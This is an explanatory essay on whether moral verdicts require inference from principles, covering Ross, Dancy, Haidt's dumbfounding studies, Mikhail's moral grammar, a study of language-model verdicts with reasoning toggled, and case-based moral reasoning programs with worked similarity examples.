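# Moral judgment by cases and pattern recognition, and how to check it against logic

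## Moral verdicts with and without stated reasoning

A moral verdict is a judgment that a particular act is permissible, impermissible or required. People make such judgments every day, about broken promises, small lies and refused favours, and they rarely give an argument first. Philosophers have long disagreed about how people reach these verdicts, including whether a sound verdict has to rest on a general principle. The disagreement now matters in practice because programmers build systems that return moral verdicts, and some of those systems have no moral principles written into them.

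Two people can reach the same moral verdict even if only one of them derives it from a general premise. Ross (1930), in *The Right and the Good*, imagines having promised to meet a friend for some trivial purpose, then finding that he could prevent a serious accident by breaking the engagement. He thinks he would be justified in breaking it. Someone could reach that verdict by a syllogism, an argument that joins a general premise to a particular one: anyone who can prevent a serious accident by breaking a trivial promise may break it; this man can; so he may. Someone else might reach it without ever formulating the general premise. She remembers a colleague who missed a lunch to drive an injured cyclist to hospital, and a neighbour who left a guest waiting at the station because a child had gone missing, and she recognises this as another case of that kind.

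### Inference and intuition

Boghossian (2012), in *What is inference?*, uses "inference" for reasoning in which a person starts with some beliefs and adds new ones or gives up old ones as a result. For example, I wake up and remember that it rained last night, I know that the streets are wet if it rained, and I conclude that the streets are wet. This takes hardly any effort. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman distinguishes fast, automatic thinking (System 1) from slow, effortful thinking (System 2), and Boghossian puts the rain example between the two, at "System 1.5". His account of inference covers everything from that level up. It therefore excludes intuitive responses to thought experiments, which he gives as an example of System 1.

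Under Boghossian's "Taking Condition", which Hlobil quotes in *Against Boghossian, Wright, and Broome on Inference*, a thinker makes an inference only if they take the premises to support the conclusion and draw the conclusion because of that. It is not enough that one belief causes another. For example, the sight of a uniform may lead someone to trust a stranger even though they never treated the uniform as evidence of anything.

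Explicit inference is narrower still, because both its premises and its steps to a conclusion must be stated. The person choosing shoes infers without stating anything. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Reasoning* (2003) allows for this kind of inference, which it calls tacit reasoning. It works much like explicit reasoning, but without any explicit attempt to reach a well-supported answer. A verdict given without an argument may therefore come from an unstated inference or from no inference at all.

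The word "intuition" is used loosely. Bedke's *Intuitionism in Ethics* begins with two trolley cases, in which a runaway trolley will kill five people unless you intervene. In one, you can turn it onto a side track, where it will kill one person. In the other, you can push a large man off a footbridge into its path. Most readers will have an answer to each case before they have an argument for it. Some philosophers explain such answers by appeal to self-evident propositions, which anyone who adequately understands them is justified in believing. Others appeal to mastery of the concepts involved, while many psychologists class intuitions as the output of fast, System 1 processing. Bedke objects that the psychologists' account, without finer distinctions, groups intuitions with hunches and impulses.

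The account that best fits verdicts on cases treats an intuition as a seeming, a state in which something seems true to a person who has not inferred it from premises. A person can have a seeming without believing it. A stick half in water looks bent to people who know it is straight, and an act can likewise still seem wrong to someone who has concluded that it is permissible. When a person does accept what seems true, they make a non-inferential judgment, which may or may not be justified. Intuitionists hold that some moral beliefs have a justification that does not derive from any other belief, and they usually add that later reflection can overturn it.

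### Judging by comparison and by training

How someone recognises a case as like others can be explained. In case-based reasoning, a judge decides a new case by comparing it with a case base, a collection of described cases and their verdicts. According to the philosopher Guarini, people in ethics and law use a source case, on which they agree, to settle a target case, on which they do not, because the relevant similarities warrant the same treatment despite the differences. The best-known example is Judith Jarvis Thomson's. You wake to find that kidnappers have connected you to a famous violinist, who will die unless he uses your kidneys for nine months. Thomson argued that if you may disconnect yourself, a woman pregnant through rape may have an abortion, since in both cases force has made one life dependent on another.

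It is disputed whether an argument like this relies on an unstated rule. In 1996 the legal theorist Scott Brewer called those who deny that analogy contains any deductive step "mystics". Guarini answers that researchers in law and artificial intelligence have built working models of case comparison, many of which deduce nothing from an exceptionless rule. For instance, a program can calculate which decided case is nearest to the new one. The existence of such models refutes the charge of mysticism, but it doesn't settle whether the nearest case is the right one to follow.

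An artificial neural network consists of simple units joined by connections of adjustable strength. During training, an algorithm presents described cases with their correct verdicts and adjusts the connections until the network's outputs match. The network can then classify new cases. Its builders write rules, such as the one for adjusting the connections, but Guarini points out that these are not moral rules. This is why the philosopher Jonathan Dancy has suggested that networks might show how someone could learn right from wrong without principles. A trained network keeps only the connection strengths, so a user cannot look up which precedents decided a case, as they could with a case base.

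Alcaraz, Knoks and Streit, in *Estimating Weights of Reasons Using Metaheuristics*, compare two ways of giving a system moral information. When programmers encode the information by hand, anyone can read what the system relies on, but the programmers must foresee every way context might matter. A system that learns from examples can pick up very complex information without that work, but nobody can be sure what it has learned.

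### Total and contributory standards

Much of the argument about principles depends on an ambiguity in ordinary moral sentences. Guarini's example is "Killing is wrong". Read as a total standard, the sentence has no exceptions, so together with the fact that Jack killed Jill, it deductively entails that Jack did something wrong. The premises still entail this whatever else we learn, even if Jill was attacking Jack with a knife.

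When read as a contributory standard, the same sentence means only that killing counts against an act. Suppose Jill kills Jack in self-defence. The killing counts towards "impermissible" and the self-defence towards "permissible". If the self-defence outweighs the killing, the act is permissible all things considered. The standard still holds, because it doesn't determine the overall verdict. Guarini distinguishes a strong version, in which a feature always contributes the same amount, from a weaker one, in which it always counts in the same direction but the amount can vary with the circumstances.

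Another way to accommodate self-defence is to rewrite the rule. Väyrynen, in *Moral Generalism and Moral Particularism*, notes that most people expect moral principles to need some refinement to deal with exceptions of this sort. "Killing is wrong except in self-defence" is again a total standard, and a verdict again follows from it. But it is difficult to know when the list of exceptions is complete.

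Ross took the contributory view of promises. An act that breaks a promise in order to relieve someone's distress "tends to be wrong" as a breach of promise and "tends to be right" as a relief of distress. Even when relieving distress outweighs the promise, the promise still counts, and Ross observes that we feel compunction and think we owe the other person something to make up for breaking it. He held that whether the act is right overall depends on its whole nature, and that no principle takes us from the separate considerations to the conclusion. He compares this judgment to one about a poem, which may be beautiful in some respects and not in others. Nobody works out the poem's overall beauty by logic from its particular merits and defects. Ross was certain of the general principles, which he thought as self-evident as the axioms of mathematics, but he considered verdicts on particular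 acts to be never more than probable opinion.

### What particularists and generalists disagree about

Generalism is the view that sound moral judgment depends on a suitable supply of principles. Particularism denies this. Dancy, its best-known defender, distinguishes several versions of particularism, which vary in strength, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism*. The strongest holds that there are no defensible moral principles. The version he thinks most defensible grants that there may be some, but holds that the rationality of moral thought does not depend on them. Ross is a generalist about what counts for and against an act, but close to a particularist about the final verdict.

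The particularist's main argument is the holism of reasons, the claim that a reason in one case may be no reason in another, or a reason on the opposite side. Dancy's first example comes from outside ethics. If something looks red to me, that is normally a reason to believe it is red. But if I know I have taken a drug that makes blue things look red and red things look blue, it is a reason to believe the thing is blue. Reasons for action can change in the same way. An act's illegality usually counts against it, but may count in its favour for someone protesting against a law that ought not to exist. If moral reasons are like this too, even contributory standards are hard to defend. For example, Dancy asks what force a promise has if I have promised not to keep my next three promises.

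Generalists can reply by building the circumstances into the principle. The reason to act is then that one promised, without being forced, to do something that is not itself immoral. Dancy answers that this confuses a reason with a condition for it, since the absence of force is not a reason to keep a promise but allows the promise to be one. The distinction is a good one, but it supports particularism less than it may seem to, because the conditions could themselves follow a pattern that someone could write down. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* (2016) gives Kant as an example of how a principle can govern the way a reason varies from case to case. On one reading of him, the fact that an act would make someone happy counts in its favour when the pursuit of that happiness is consistent with the moral law, and otherwise counts for nothing.

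The two sides also describe the experienced judge differently. Particularists often liken moral judgment to perception, saying that a person of good character looks at a situation and sees what it calls for. Generalists reply that a fluent speaker can see at once that a sentence is ungrammatical, although grammar has rules. This shows that moral principles may exist even when a judge consults none, but not that the judge needs to know them. Even the sentence "that is stealing, and therefore wrong" can be read either way. A generalist reads it as a shortened syllogism that leaves out the premise "stealing is wrong". Dancy reads it as containing no inference, only a statement that the act is wrong and that its being stealing is the reason.

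Generalists and particularists both accept that two cases which deserve different verdicts must differ in some relevant respect, the idea behind the requirements known as supervenience and universalizability. They disagree about what a person must be able to offer when challenged. A generalist may demand a principle that separates the two cases, while a particularist may ask only for some reason to treat them differently.

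### The promise example

A small set of invented cases illustrates these ideas. In each case, someone breaks a promise, and up to four factors are present. A factor is a feature of a case that counts towards one verdict rather than the other. Two factors favour "permissible": breaking the promise prevents an injury (p1), and the promise-breaker warned the other person in time (p2). Two favour "impermissible": the other person suffers a serious loss (w1), and the promise-breaker gains money (w2). Three cases already have verdicts.

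| Case | Factors present | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| A | p1, prevents an injury; w1, serious loss to the other person | Permissible |
| B | p2, warning in time; w2, promise-breaker gains money | Impermissible |
| C | p2, warning in time | Permissible |

Readers might have decided the three cases differently, but that doesn't matter here. The verdicts stand in for past decisions that a new judge inherits.

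The total standard "breaking a promise is always impermissible" conflicts with A and C. "Breaking a promise is permissible whenever one gives warning in time" conflicts with B. "Breaking a promise is permissible whenever it prevents an injury" and "breaking a promise is impermissible whenever the promise-breaker gains money" both fit all three cases. But these two standards give opposite verdicts when someone prevents an injury by breaking a promise and also makes money from it. At least one of them must be rejected, and the decided cases do not determine which.

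Contributory standards accommodate the new case more easily, but they don't decide it. In A, preventing the injury outweighed the loss. B and C differ only in the money, so the money must have made the difference to the verdict in B. Neither comparison weighs preventing an injury against gaining money, so somebody still has to do that. A particularist would object that the example treats each factor as always counting for an act or always counting against it. A warning usually lets the other person make other plans, but one that amounts to a threat ("pay me more or I shall not come") might make the breach worse.

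### Producing a verdict and checking it

Suppose someone judges on sight that the act in case A was permissible, but also accepts that breaking a promise is always impermissible. If the act broke a promise, the principle implies that it was impermissible, so the verdict and the principle cannot both be true. The contradiction is the same whether the verdict came from a syllogism, a memory of similar cases or a trained network, so we can detect it without knowing how the person reached the verdict.

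Harman (2011) gives the general reason in *Notes on Practical Reasoning*. The rules of formal logic are rules of implication, which specify which propositions follow from which, and not rules of inference, which are instructions for changing one's mind. Someone who believes P, and believes that if P then Q, need not go on to believe Q. They may have strong grounds for rejecting Q, and then they should give up one of the other two beliefs. Logic does not determine which one, so the person in the example could abandon the principle or change the verdict on A.

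Harman also warns against inferring how someone reasoned from the argument they give. A written argument runs in a line from premises to conclusion, but the thinking behind it almost certainly does not. He cites experiments with simulated trials in which subjects gave their opinions on general questions of evidence, such as how far to trust a certain sort of eyewitness identification, and then decided a difficult case. Subjects disagreed about whether the defendant was guilty, but both groups were very confident, and their opinions on the general questions had shifted. Deciding the case had partly shaped their principles, so a stated principle is poor evidence of how someone reached a verdict.

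A derivation doesn't guarantee a good verdict either. The principle "breaking a promise is always impermissible" validly implies that the promise-breaker in case C acted impermissibly, which contradicts the decision already made. We therefore need to ask separately whether a person or a program can judge well without deriving its verdicts, and whether anyone can still check those verdicts by logic.

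## How to tell whether a verdict was inferred, and whether it needed to be

Calling a verdict intuitive can mean that the person did no conscious reasoning before reaching it, that they did not infer it unconsciously either, or that they can be justified in holding it without support from other beliefs. None of these implies the others. For example, a bank clerk may see at a glance, without conscious reasoning, that a signature is forged. Her visual system may still have compared the strokes with those on file, and her manager may be right to want evidence before refusing payment.

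### Conscious reasoning

In *The Emotional Dog and Its Rational Tail*, Haidt (2001) argues that conscious reasoning rarely causes moral verdicts. He defines moral reasoning as conscious mental activity that transforms information about people to reach a judgment. A moral intuition is the sudden appearance of a judgment in consciousness, with a feeling of good or bad, without awareness of having searched, weighed evidence or inferred anything. On these definitions, a judgment reached by unconscious inference counts as an intuition, so Haidt's theory could be correct even if people infer all their verdicts unconsciously.

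In Haidt's social intuitionist model, a person reaches a verdict by intuition and then looks for arguments to support it. Reasoning affects verdicts mostly through conversation, when those arguments trigger new intuitions in other people. People are also influenced just by knowing that a friend has judged a certain way. Haidt allows two rarer ways for private thought to change a verdict. A person may override a weak intuition by logic alone, or may imagine being in someone else's position and have a competing intuition.

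The best-known evidence is moral dumbfounding, the stubborn and puzzled maintenance of a moral verdict without reasons to support it. In *Moral dumbfounding*, Björklund, Haidt and Murphy (2000) interviewed people about stories written to be harmless. In one, the adult siblings Julie and Mark have sex once on holiday, use two forms of contraception, keep it secret and feel closer afterwards. In another, a laboratory assistant cooks and eats a piece of a donated corpse that was due for cremation. For comparison, the study included a dilemma with obvious reasons on both sides, in which a man steals a drug to save his dying wife. An interviewer argued against each subject's reasons, for instance by pointing out that nobody had come to harm. Approval of what Julie and Mark did rose from 20% at the start to 32% at the end. Many of those who still disapproved said that they could not explain why.

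Royzman, Kim and Leeman (2015), in *The curious tale of Julie and Mark*, replied that the subjects did have reasons, but the interviewer had ruled them out. They asked 24 students to rate how believable the story was, from 0 to 100. The students readily believed that the siblings would keep their secret (an average of 83), but not that their relationship would be unharmed (25) or that there would be no bad consequences (20). The researchers then interviewed 28 other students in the style of the original study. Of these, 21 disapproved, and none changed their minds. After the interviewer insisted that no harm had occurred or would occur, they cited an average of 0.28 reasons from a list of five, down from 2.04. Fifteen said at some point that they had no strong reason but felt the act was wrong, yet all 21 also said they could not believe that it would have no bad consequences. When the researchers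 asked about this mismatch, most of the students said they had felt under pressure, or had thought they were supposed to answer as if harm were impossible.

In a third study, of 53 students, Royzman and colleagues looked for people who had no reason to object to the siblings' act. To qualify, students had to believe that the act was harmless and accept the principle that breaking a moral norm is wrong only when it harms someone. Fourteen qualified, and four of them had disapproved of the act. In interviews, one of the four changed her verdict, one gave up the principle, and one explained that he had only been reporting what society thinks. The fourth kept his verdict but could not reconcile it with his other answers, which made him the only dumbfounded person in the sample.

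McHugh, McGann and colleagues, in *Reasons or Rationalisations*, objected that agreeing with a reason does not show that the reason produced the verdict. Suppose Pat turns down a swim because it is too much effort, and John adds that the beach will be crowded anyway. Pat may answer "exactly", but the crowd played no part in his decision. So McHugh and colleagues excluded only people who both agreed with a principle about harm or norms and had mentioned it without prompting. In their largest study, 88 of 502 participants chose the answer "It's wrong but I can't think of a reason". Under the new rule 294 participants remained, of whom 52 had given that answer. The rule that Royzman and colleagues used left 84, of whom 9 had given it. Dumbfounding therefore seems to be real but uncommon. *Moral Dumbfounding*, a set of lecture notes, reports that researchers have also found it in samples from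 China, India, and the Middle East and North Africa, though the story that produced it most often was not always the same.

Another of their tests is less convincing. They asked people whether boxing and contact sports are wrong, and found that only one person in a sample of 111 applied the harm principle consistently. The test treats "it is wrong to do what may cause harm" as a rule without exceptions. If the risk of harm merely counts against an act, someone can consistently condemn the siblings and accept boxing.

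Harman's warning about stated arguments applies to these interviews too. People may have reasoned and forgotten the steps, or they may have good reasons that played no part in their verdicts. Interfering with reasoning is a more direct test, since a distracting task ought to disturb any verdict that depends on conscious thought. In *Cognitive Load Can Reduce Reason-Giving in a Moral Dumbfounding Task*, McHugh, McGann and colleagues (2023) gave such a task to some of their 1,686 participants. It made people less likely to give reasons and more likely to be dumbfounded, but it did not change their verdicts. Haidt's model predicts this result, although according to the lecture notes, the result for the Julie and Mark story alone was inconclusive.

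Conscious reasoning is often unnecessary for a moral verdict, but it can change the verdict when people are asked to reason. PsyPost's *Reflective reasoning enhances norm sensitivity in moral dilemmas* describes three experiments, with 165, 249 and 503 participants, in which researchers told some people to think about reasons and others to rely on intuition. Those who thought about reasons were more likely to oppose acts that caused harm and to support acts that prevented it.

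### Unconscious inference and learned values

On the intuitionist view, as Cushman, Young and Greene (2010) describe it in *Our multi-system moral psychology*, rapid, automatic and unconscious processes produce moral verdicts. This description leaves open whether those processes are inferences.

The legal scholar John Mikhail thinks that people compute moral verdicts using rules they cannot state. His framework, set out in *Universal moral grammar*, builds on the generalists' comparison of morality with grammar. He illustrates it with the two trolley cases. In a sample of 40 people, verdicts on turning the trolley differed sharply from verdicts on pushing the man, and the subjects could not say why. Mikhail's slides *Machine Learning and Human Cognition* (2017) quote one of them: "My reaction is intuitive and I realize not logically justifiable."

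Mikhail proposes that the mind turns each story into a tree of acts, arranged by time and purpose. In the footbridge case, the agent grabs the man and throws him, and the train hits him, which stops it from killing the five. Grabbing, throwing and hitting are all battery, the legal term for harmful or unwanted contact with someone's body, and all are steps toward saving the five. In the other case, the agent throws a switch and the train turns, which saves the five. The train then hits the man on the side track, so the battery and the death are side effects, on a separate branch of the tree. A rule such as the doctrine of double effect, which can permit harm as a side effect but not as a means, then gives different verdicts in the two cases. If Mikhail is right, a person who says "I just know" has applied a principle to a description of the case without being aware of either.

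A set of rules can match people's verdicts even if people don't use those rules to reach them. *John Mikhail on Moral Intuitions* describes the aim as a set of principles that generates every possible moral intuition and assigns each one a structure. Any other process that gave the same verdicts would fit the data just as well.

One rival explanation is that people have learned to feel bad about certain kinds of act. The psychologist Fiery Cushman bases his version on a distinction from research on learning. A model-free system stores a value for each kind of act and adjusts it after each experience:

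new value = old value + α × (outcome − old value)

Here α is a number between 0 and 1 that sets the speed of learning. Suppose pushing people starts with a value of 0, each push leads to a punishment worth −1, and α is 0.5. After three pushes the value is −0.875. On the footbridge, pushing still feels bad even though this push would save five people, because the system stores the value of pushing and no record of why it was bad. A model-based system instead works out the likely results of the act at hand:

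value of an act = sum over outcomes of (probability of the outcome × value of the outcome)

If each death counts as −1, pushing scores −1 and doing nothing scores −5, so this system favours pushing. *Controlled and Automatic Processes in Moral Decision-Making* (Raia, 2025) summarises the contrast as rigid learning versus a more flexible method that takes more effort. The neuroscientist Molly Crockett adds a third system, consisting of inborn reactions such as recoiling from a threat.

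The philosopher Peter Railton has a higher opinion of learned intuition. He argues that our feelings respond flexibly to risks and values, much as an experienced driver slows down before knowing what looked wrong. Raia builds on this idea, suggesting that people who condemn Julie and Mark may be responding to the risk the siblings took, even though it turned out well. Raia also discusses theories that past reflection trains later intuitions. If those are right, a verdict that involves no reasoning today may depend a good deal on reasoning from years ago. Most experiments would miss this, because they examine only the moments before a verdict.

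Mikhail's account and the learned-value account are hard to tell apart with ordinary trolley cases. In 2009 Joshua Greene and colleagues reported that about three people in ten approved of pushing the man off the footbridge, but about six in ten approved of using a switch to drop him through a trapdoor. His death is a means to saving the five either way, so the difference looks like a learned aversion to pushing. But Mikhail can explain it too, because he counts grabbing and throwing the man as extra batteries, which the trapdoor avoids.

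A better test would use acts nobody has learned anything about, such as operating an invented machine. If people work out their verdicts from the structure of the act, they should distinguish harm as a means from harm as a side effect the first time they see the machine. If they rely on stored values, the distinction should appear only after experience with the machine, and different experiences should lead to different verdicts on acts with the same structure.

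Another test is to remove the harm and keep the movement. In 2012 Cushman and colleagues had people perform pretend attacks, such as hitting an experimenter's artificial leg with a hammer. Performing these acts produced a stronger bodily stress response than watching someone else perform them. Everyone knew that nobody would be hurt, so Mikhail's tree would contain no battery. The result is good evidence that people have learned aversions to certain movements, but the researchers measured stress, not moral verdicts. People may also learn to attach a bad value to using someone as a means. Both accounts would then be partly right, and the remaining disagreement would be about whether the distinction is innate.

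Whether these processes count as inference depends on the definition. The computation Mikhail describes applies rules to a representation, which is inference in a broad sense, while looking up a stored value is not. Neither would count under Boghossian's Taking Condition, because the person does not take any premises to support a conclusion. So psychologists have not shown that intuitive verdicts are free of inference.

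### Does a verdict need support from other beliefs?

The cause of a verdict does not settle whether anyone is justified in holding it. Haidt says his model describes how people judge, not how they ought to. *Psychologists Mangle Philosophy* (2008), a blog post, criticises him and Fredrik Björklund for later drawing philosophical conclusions from the model, including that moral facts hold only relative to a community. To draw conclusions about justification from psychology, we need a further premise about whether the process that produces verdicts usually gets things right.

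Ross's self-evident principles are the classic example of moral knowledge that requires no proof. He thought anyone mature enough could grasp them by giving them enough attention. In his account, we first notice that a particular act tends to be right because it keeps a promise, and we come to see the general principle by reflecting on such cases. But he did not claim the same certainty for verdicts on what to do overall, so his view gives less support to intuitive verdicts than it may seem to.

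Robert Audi, a contemporary intuitionist, developed this view. He points out that a self-evident proposition need not be obvious, since understanding it adequately may take time, and that it may also be provable from something else. Audi distinguishes a conclusion of inference, which a person draws from premises, from a conclusion of reflection, which comes from considering something as a whole. For instance, someone might reread a letter several times and conclude that it is insincere, without treating any sentence in it as a premise. This distinction extends the case for non-inferential justification from principles to particular verdicts.

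Intuitionists can also appeal to a regress argument. If every moral belief needed support from another one, the chain of support would go on forever or return to where it began. It could end in purely factual beliefs only if facts alone could establish a moral conclusion, which many philosophers deny. So if anyone has justified moral beliefs, some must be justified without inference. McKay (2023) argues in *Can Rational Reflection Save Moral Knowledge from Debunking?* that moral reflection is not autonomous, because it depends on a prior grasp of moral matters. This makes it hard to see how inference could replace intuition altogether, but it also means that mistakes in our intuitions can carry over into reflection.

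The regress argument has two weaknesses. Philosophers who think that beliefs can support one another in a network do not accept that a chain of support needs an end. Even if it does, the argument does not show where that end is, so it gives no reason to start from a verdict on case A in the promise example, where someone prevents an injury but causes a friend a serious loss. We could use Audi's account to identify starting points, but only if we can tell when someone has understood a proposition adequately. Particularists appear to understand "a promise always counts in favour of keeping it" perfectly well, yet they reject it. If an intuitionist's only evidence that they have misunderstood it is that they disagree, the test of understanding gives us no independent way to identify starting points.

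Walter Sinnott-Armstrong attacks non-inferential justification with evidence from psychology. A framing effect occurs when people judge the same facts differently because of the wording or the order of presentation. In a famous experiment, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked people to choose between two programmes against a disease that threatened 600 lives. When one programme would "save 200", 72% chose it over a gamble. When they described the same programme as one under which 400 would die, 22% chose it. Other researchers have found framing effects in trolley cases. Sinnott-Armstrong's argument then runs as follows:

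1. Wording and order do not affect whether a moral verdict is true.
2. They do affect many moral intuitions, so many of those intuitions are unreliable.
3. Someone who knows this needs a reason to think that a particular intuition is not one of the unreliable ones.
4. Such a reason is inferential support, so the intuition is not justified without it.

His reasoning resembles that of someone who knows that many thermometers in a box are faulty. It would be unwise to trust one without testing it, even if it happened to be accurate.

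How much wording effects count against moral intuitions depends on their size. If 72% of one group choose an option, and 22% of a similar group choose it when it is worded differently, the wording must decide the answer for at least half of the people. If the figures were 60% and 50%, it might affect only a tenth of them. Joanna Demaree-Cotton re-examined the moral experiments in 2016 and concluded that intuitions are much more reliable than Sinnott-Armstrong had supposed. But irrelevant factors other than wording can also affect moral judgments. *Moral preference reversals* (2024) reports that these judgments can reverse completely when people express them through a different task.

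The final step of the argument can also be questioned. If I see a red wall and then wonder whether the lamp is giving off red light, checking the lamp removes my doubt, but I still believe the wall is red because I see it. Similarly, knowing that my verdict on case A stays the same under different wordings could remove a doubt about the verdict without becoming the premise I infer it from. Sinnott-Armstrong could answer that I am now justified only because I have this knowledge, and that this is all he means by needing inferential support. He seems right about that, at least for people who know about framing effects. But this support does not have to be a derivation from a moral principle. Someone could get it by describing case A first as preventing an injury and then as causing a friend a serious loss, and seeing whether their verdict changes.

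If the learned-value theory is right and intuitions come from experience, they should be more trustworthy about broken promises and small lies, where people see the results, than about new technologies or runaway trolleys. Such checks would therefore matter most in unfamiliar cases.

### Language models with reasoning turned off

Many language models can write out reasoning before they answer, and users can turn this on or off, which allows an experiment that is impossible with people. In *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?*, Madur (2026) gave five models 100 moral scenarios, three times in each setting. Each model gave a verdict, chose an ethical framework for itself from six options (such as "utilitarian" or "deontological"), and briefly explained its answer. Madur then compared the most common answers from the three runs in each setting.

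| Model | Average reasoning tokens | Verdict changed | Framework changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 33 | 1% | 9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 84 | 6% | 11% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 532 | 1% | 10% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 912 | 8% | 19% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 2,639 | 9% | 15% |

Qwen wrote about 80 times as many tokens (the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes) as Claude, so the table cannot show which model's verdicts depend most on reasoning. Gemini's "off" setting was a minimal amount of reasoning, because Google's software does not let users turn reasoning off completely.

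Madur concludes that reasoning changes the framework label a model puts on its verdict more often than the verdict itself. This resembles Haidt's view that reasons come after the judgment, but the two rates of change are not quite comparable, because a framework had six possible values and a verdict only two. Across three identical runs, verdicts differed on up to 7 of the 100 scenarios and frameworks on 4 to 22, so some of the changes in the table are probably due to chance. Comparing two separate batches of runs with reasoning off would show how many.

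Overall, the models agreed with one another about equally often whether reasoning was on or off. Madur found a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.78 without reasoning and 0.79 with it, where 1 is perfect agreement and around 0 is chance agreement. With reasoning off, the models disagreed on 21 scenarios, including the footbridge case, which only Gemini judged permissible. Turning reasoning on raised the average number of model pairs that agreed on these scenarios from 5.4 to 6.7 out of 10, and alpha from 0.08 to 0.23. Agreement rose on ten of the scenarios, fell on four and stayed the same on seven.

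That improvement is weak evidence. The range of uncertainty for the rise in alpha is −0.05 to 0.36, which includes no change. Madur also notes that the result would not be statistically significant after correcting for the number of comparisons in the study. Madur chose these scenarios because the models had disagreed on them, and if some of that disagreement was chance, a second measurement would tend to show more agreement whatever the setting. Likewise, agreement could only fall in the 79 scenarios where it had been perfect, and it fell in four of them.

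Reasoning also appeared to make some models more even-handed. Madur wrote ten sets of three scenarios that varied details such as a person's race, age or income, and counted the sets in which a model's verdicts differed. With reasoning on, the count fell from three to one for DeepSeek and from two to one for both GPT-5.5 and Qwen. In one set, DeepSeek allowed an unemployed parent with hungry children to steal food, but not a middle-class professional who was simply not paying. A model could treat those cases differently without being inconsistent, because need is a relevant difference between them.

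A model can still make inferences when its written reasoning is off. It passes its input through many layers to produce each token, and later layers can use what earlier ones worked out. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, traced how one of its models named the capital of the state containing Dallas without writing any intermediate steps. The model combined two facts in sequence, that Dallas is in Texas and that the capital of Texas is Austin. The researchers found a representation of Texas inside the network that contributed to the answer "Austin". When they replaced it with a representation of California, the model answered "Sacramento".

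A network might reach a moral verdict in the same way, by first representing a death as a means and then using that to answer "impermissible". It might instead respond to the word "push", or recall what philosophers have written about the footbridge case, which is almost certainly in its training data. Madur's experiment cannot distinguish these possibilities, because it changed only how much the models wrote before answering. To find out, researchers would have to look for a representation of the death as a means, alter it, and see whether the verdict changed.

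## Deciding a new case by comparing it with decided ones

People decided moral questions by comparing cases long before anyone programmed a computer to do it. From the fourteenth to the seventeenth century, theologians and lawyers called the practice casuistry. They analysed the circumstances of particular cases instead of strictly applying a theory (Feng, Chen and colleagues, *Case Repositories*, 2023). Later critics thought casuistry manipulative, since someone who wants to excuse an act can usually find a comparison that favours it. Albert Jonsen and Stephen Toulmin defended the method in *The Abuse of Casuistry* (1988). Both had worked with a US commission on the ethics of research on human subjects, whose members often agreed about particular cases while disagreeing about the principles behind them.

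Harris (2004), in *Methodologies for Case Studies in Engineering Ethics*, calls casuistry a "bottom-up" technique because it relies on moral intuitions rather than moral theories. Casuistry therefore inherits any bias in the verdicts it starts from.

*Case-Based Comparative Evaluation in TRUTH-TELLER* (McLaren and Ashley, 1995) summarises a casuistic procedure that the medical ethicist Carson Strong set out in 1988. Suppose a family asks a doctor not to tell a patient his diagnosis. The doctor lists the principles and professional duties that bear on the situation, the options open to her, and the factors that vary between cases of this type. For each option she then finds a paradigm, a real or invented case in which that option would be justified. The paradigm for not telling might be a patient who has asked not to be told, and the paradigm for telling might be a patient who has to choose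 between two treatments. Finally, she works out which paradigm is closest to her case.

Computer scientists developed a similar procedure for problems of all kinds. *Review of Case-Based Reasoning for LLM Agents* (Hatalis, Christou and Kondapalli, 2025) describes the standard form as a cycle of four steps: retrieve similar cases, reuse their solutions, revise the result and retain it for the future. A program also needs a description of the new case before it can retrieve similar ones, and it must map one case onto another before it can reuse a verdict.

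### Describing the case

The promise example describes each case by four factors, none of which records who received the promise. A program that uses this description therefore cannot distinguish a promise to a child from a promise to a bank. Describing a case also takes moral judgment, because marking a loss as "serious" already settles part of the question.

Truth-Teller, McLaren and Ashley's program for comparing dilemmas about whether to tell the truth, used much richer descriptions. Each listed the people involved, their relationships (from a list of about 80), the possible actions and the reasons for each action. Every reason fell under one of four headings: fairness, veracity, producing benefit or avoiding harm. The description also recorded whether a reason was altruistic, whether an ethical principle supported it, and how critical the consequences were.

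Describing cases in such detail takes a lot of work. *A Case-Based Approach to Intelligent Information Retrieval* reported that few case-based systems of its time had more than about 1,000 cases, and that those with thousands used simple descriptions. When researchers write the descriptions by hand, they may also choose the details that make their program succeed. *An Integrated Reasoning Approach to Moral Decision-Making* (Dehghani, Tomai and colleagues, 2008) describes an attempt to reduce this risk in MoralDM, a program meant to reproduce people's moral decisions. The researchers rewrote each dilemma in simplified English, and a general-purpose language system helped translate it into logic. But the system could not translate 8 of the 12 dilemmas in one experiment, so the researchers encoded those by hand.

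### Retrieving similar cases

To find similar cases, a program needs a measure of similarity. Hatalis and colleagues give a common one:

similarity of two cases = sum over features of (weight of the feature × similarity on that feature)

When every feature is either present or absent, the program can get the same ranking more simply by adding up the weights of the features on which the new case differs from each decided case. The decided case with the smallest total is the nearest.

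In a new case, X, someone makes money by breaking a promise (w2) and causes the other person a serious loss (w1). The promise-breaker gives no warning and prevents no injury. We write each case as (p1, p2, w1, w2), with 1 for a factor that is present and 0 for one that is absent, so X is (0, 0, 1, 1). We give w1 a weight of 2 because a serious loss seems especially important, and we give each of the other factors a weight of 1.

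| Decided case | Code | Differs from X in | Distance from X | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0, 1, 0) | p1, w2 | 1 + 1 = 2 | Permissible |
| B | (0, 1, 0, 1) | p2, w1 | 1 + 2 = 3 | Impermissible |
| C | (0, 1, 0, 0) | p2, w1, w2 | 1 + 2 + 1 = 4 | Permissible |

Case A is the nearest to X, so a program that copies the verdict of the nearest case will classify X as permissible. That verdict seems doubtful, because the promise-breaker in X has no justification or excuse.

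Giving the loss even more weight makes things worse. If w1 had a weight of 5, X would still be 2 away from A but 6 away from B. With equal weights, A and B would be equally close to X. The measure weights each difference by how much it matters but ignores which verdict the factor favours. The a fortiori constraint that legal theorists apply to precedents does take this into account.

A program can also exclude cases that are too far away. With a distance limit of 1, it would retrieve nothing for X and give no verdict. This avoids a bad answer, but a strict limit leaves many cases undecided.

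No set of weights is right for every purpose, because similarity depends on what the comparison is for (Rissland, 2006). Someone deciding how much compensation a promise-breaker owes should pay close attention to the size of the loss, while someone deciding how much to blame them may care more about whether they could have foreseen the loss.

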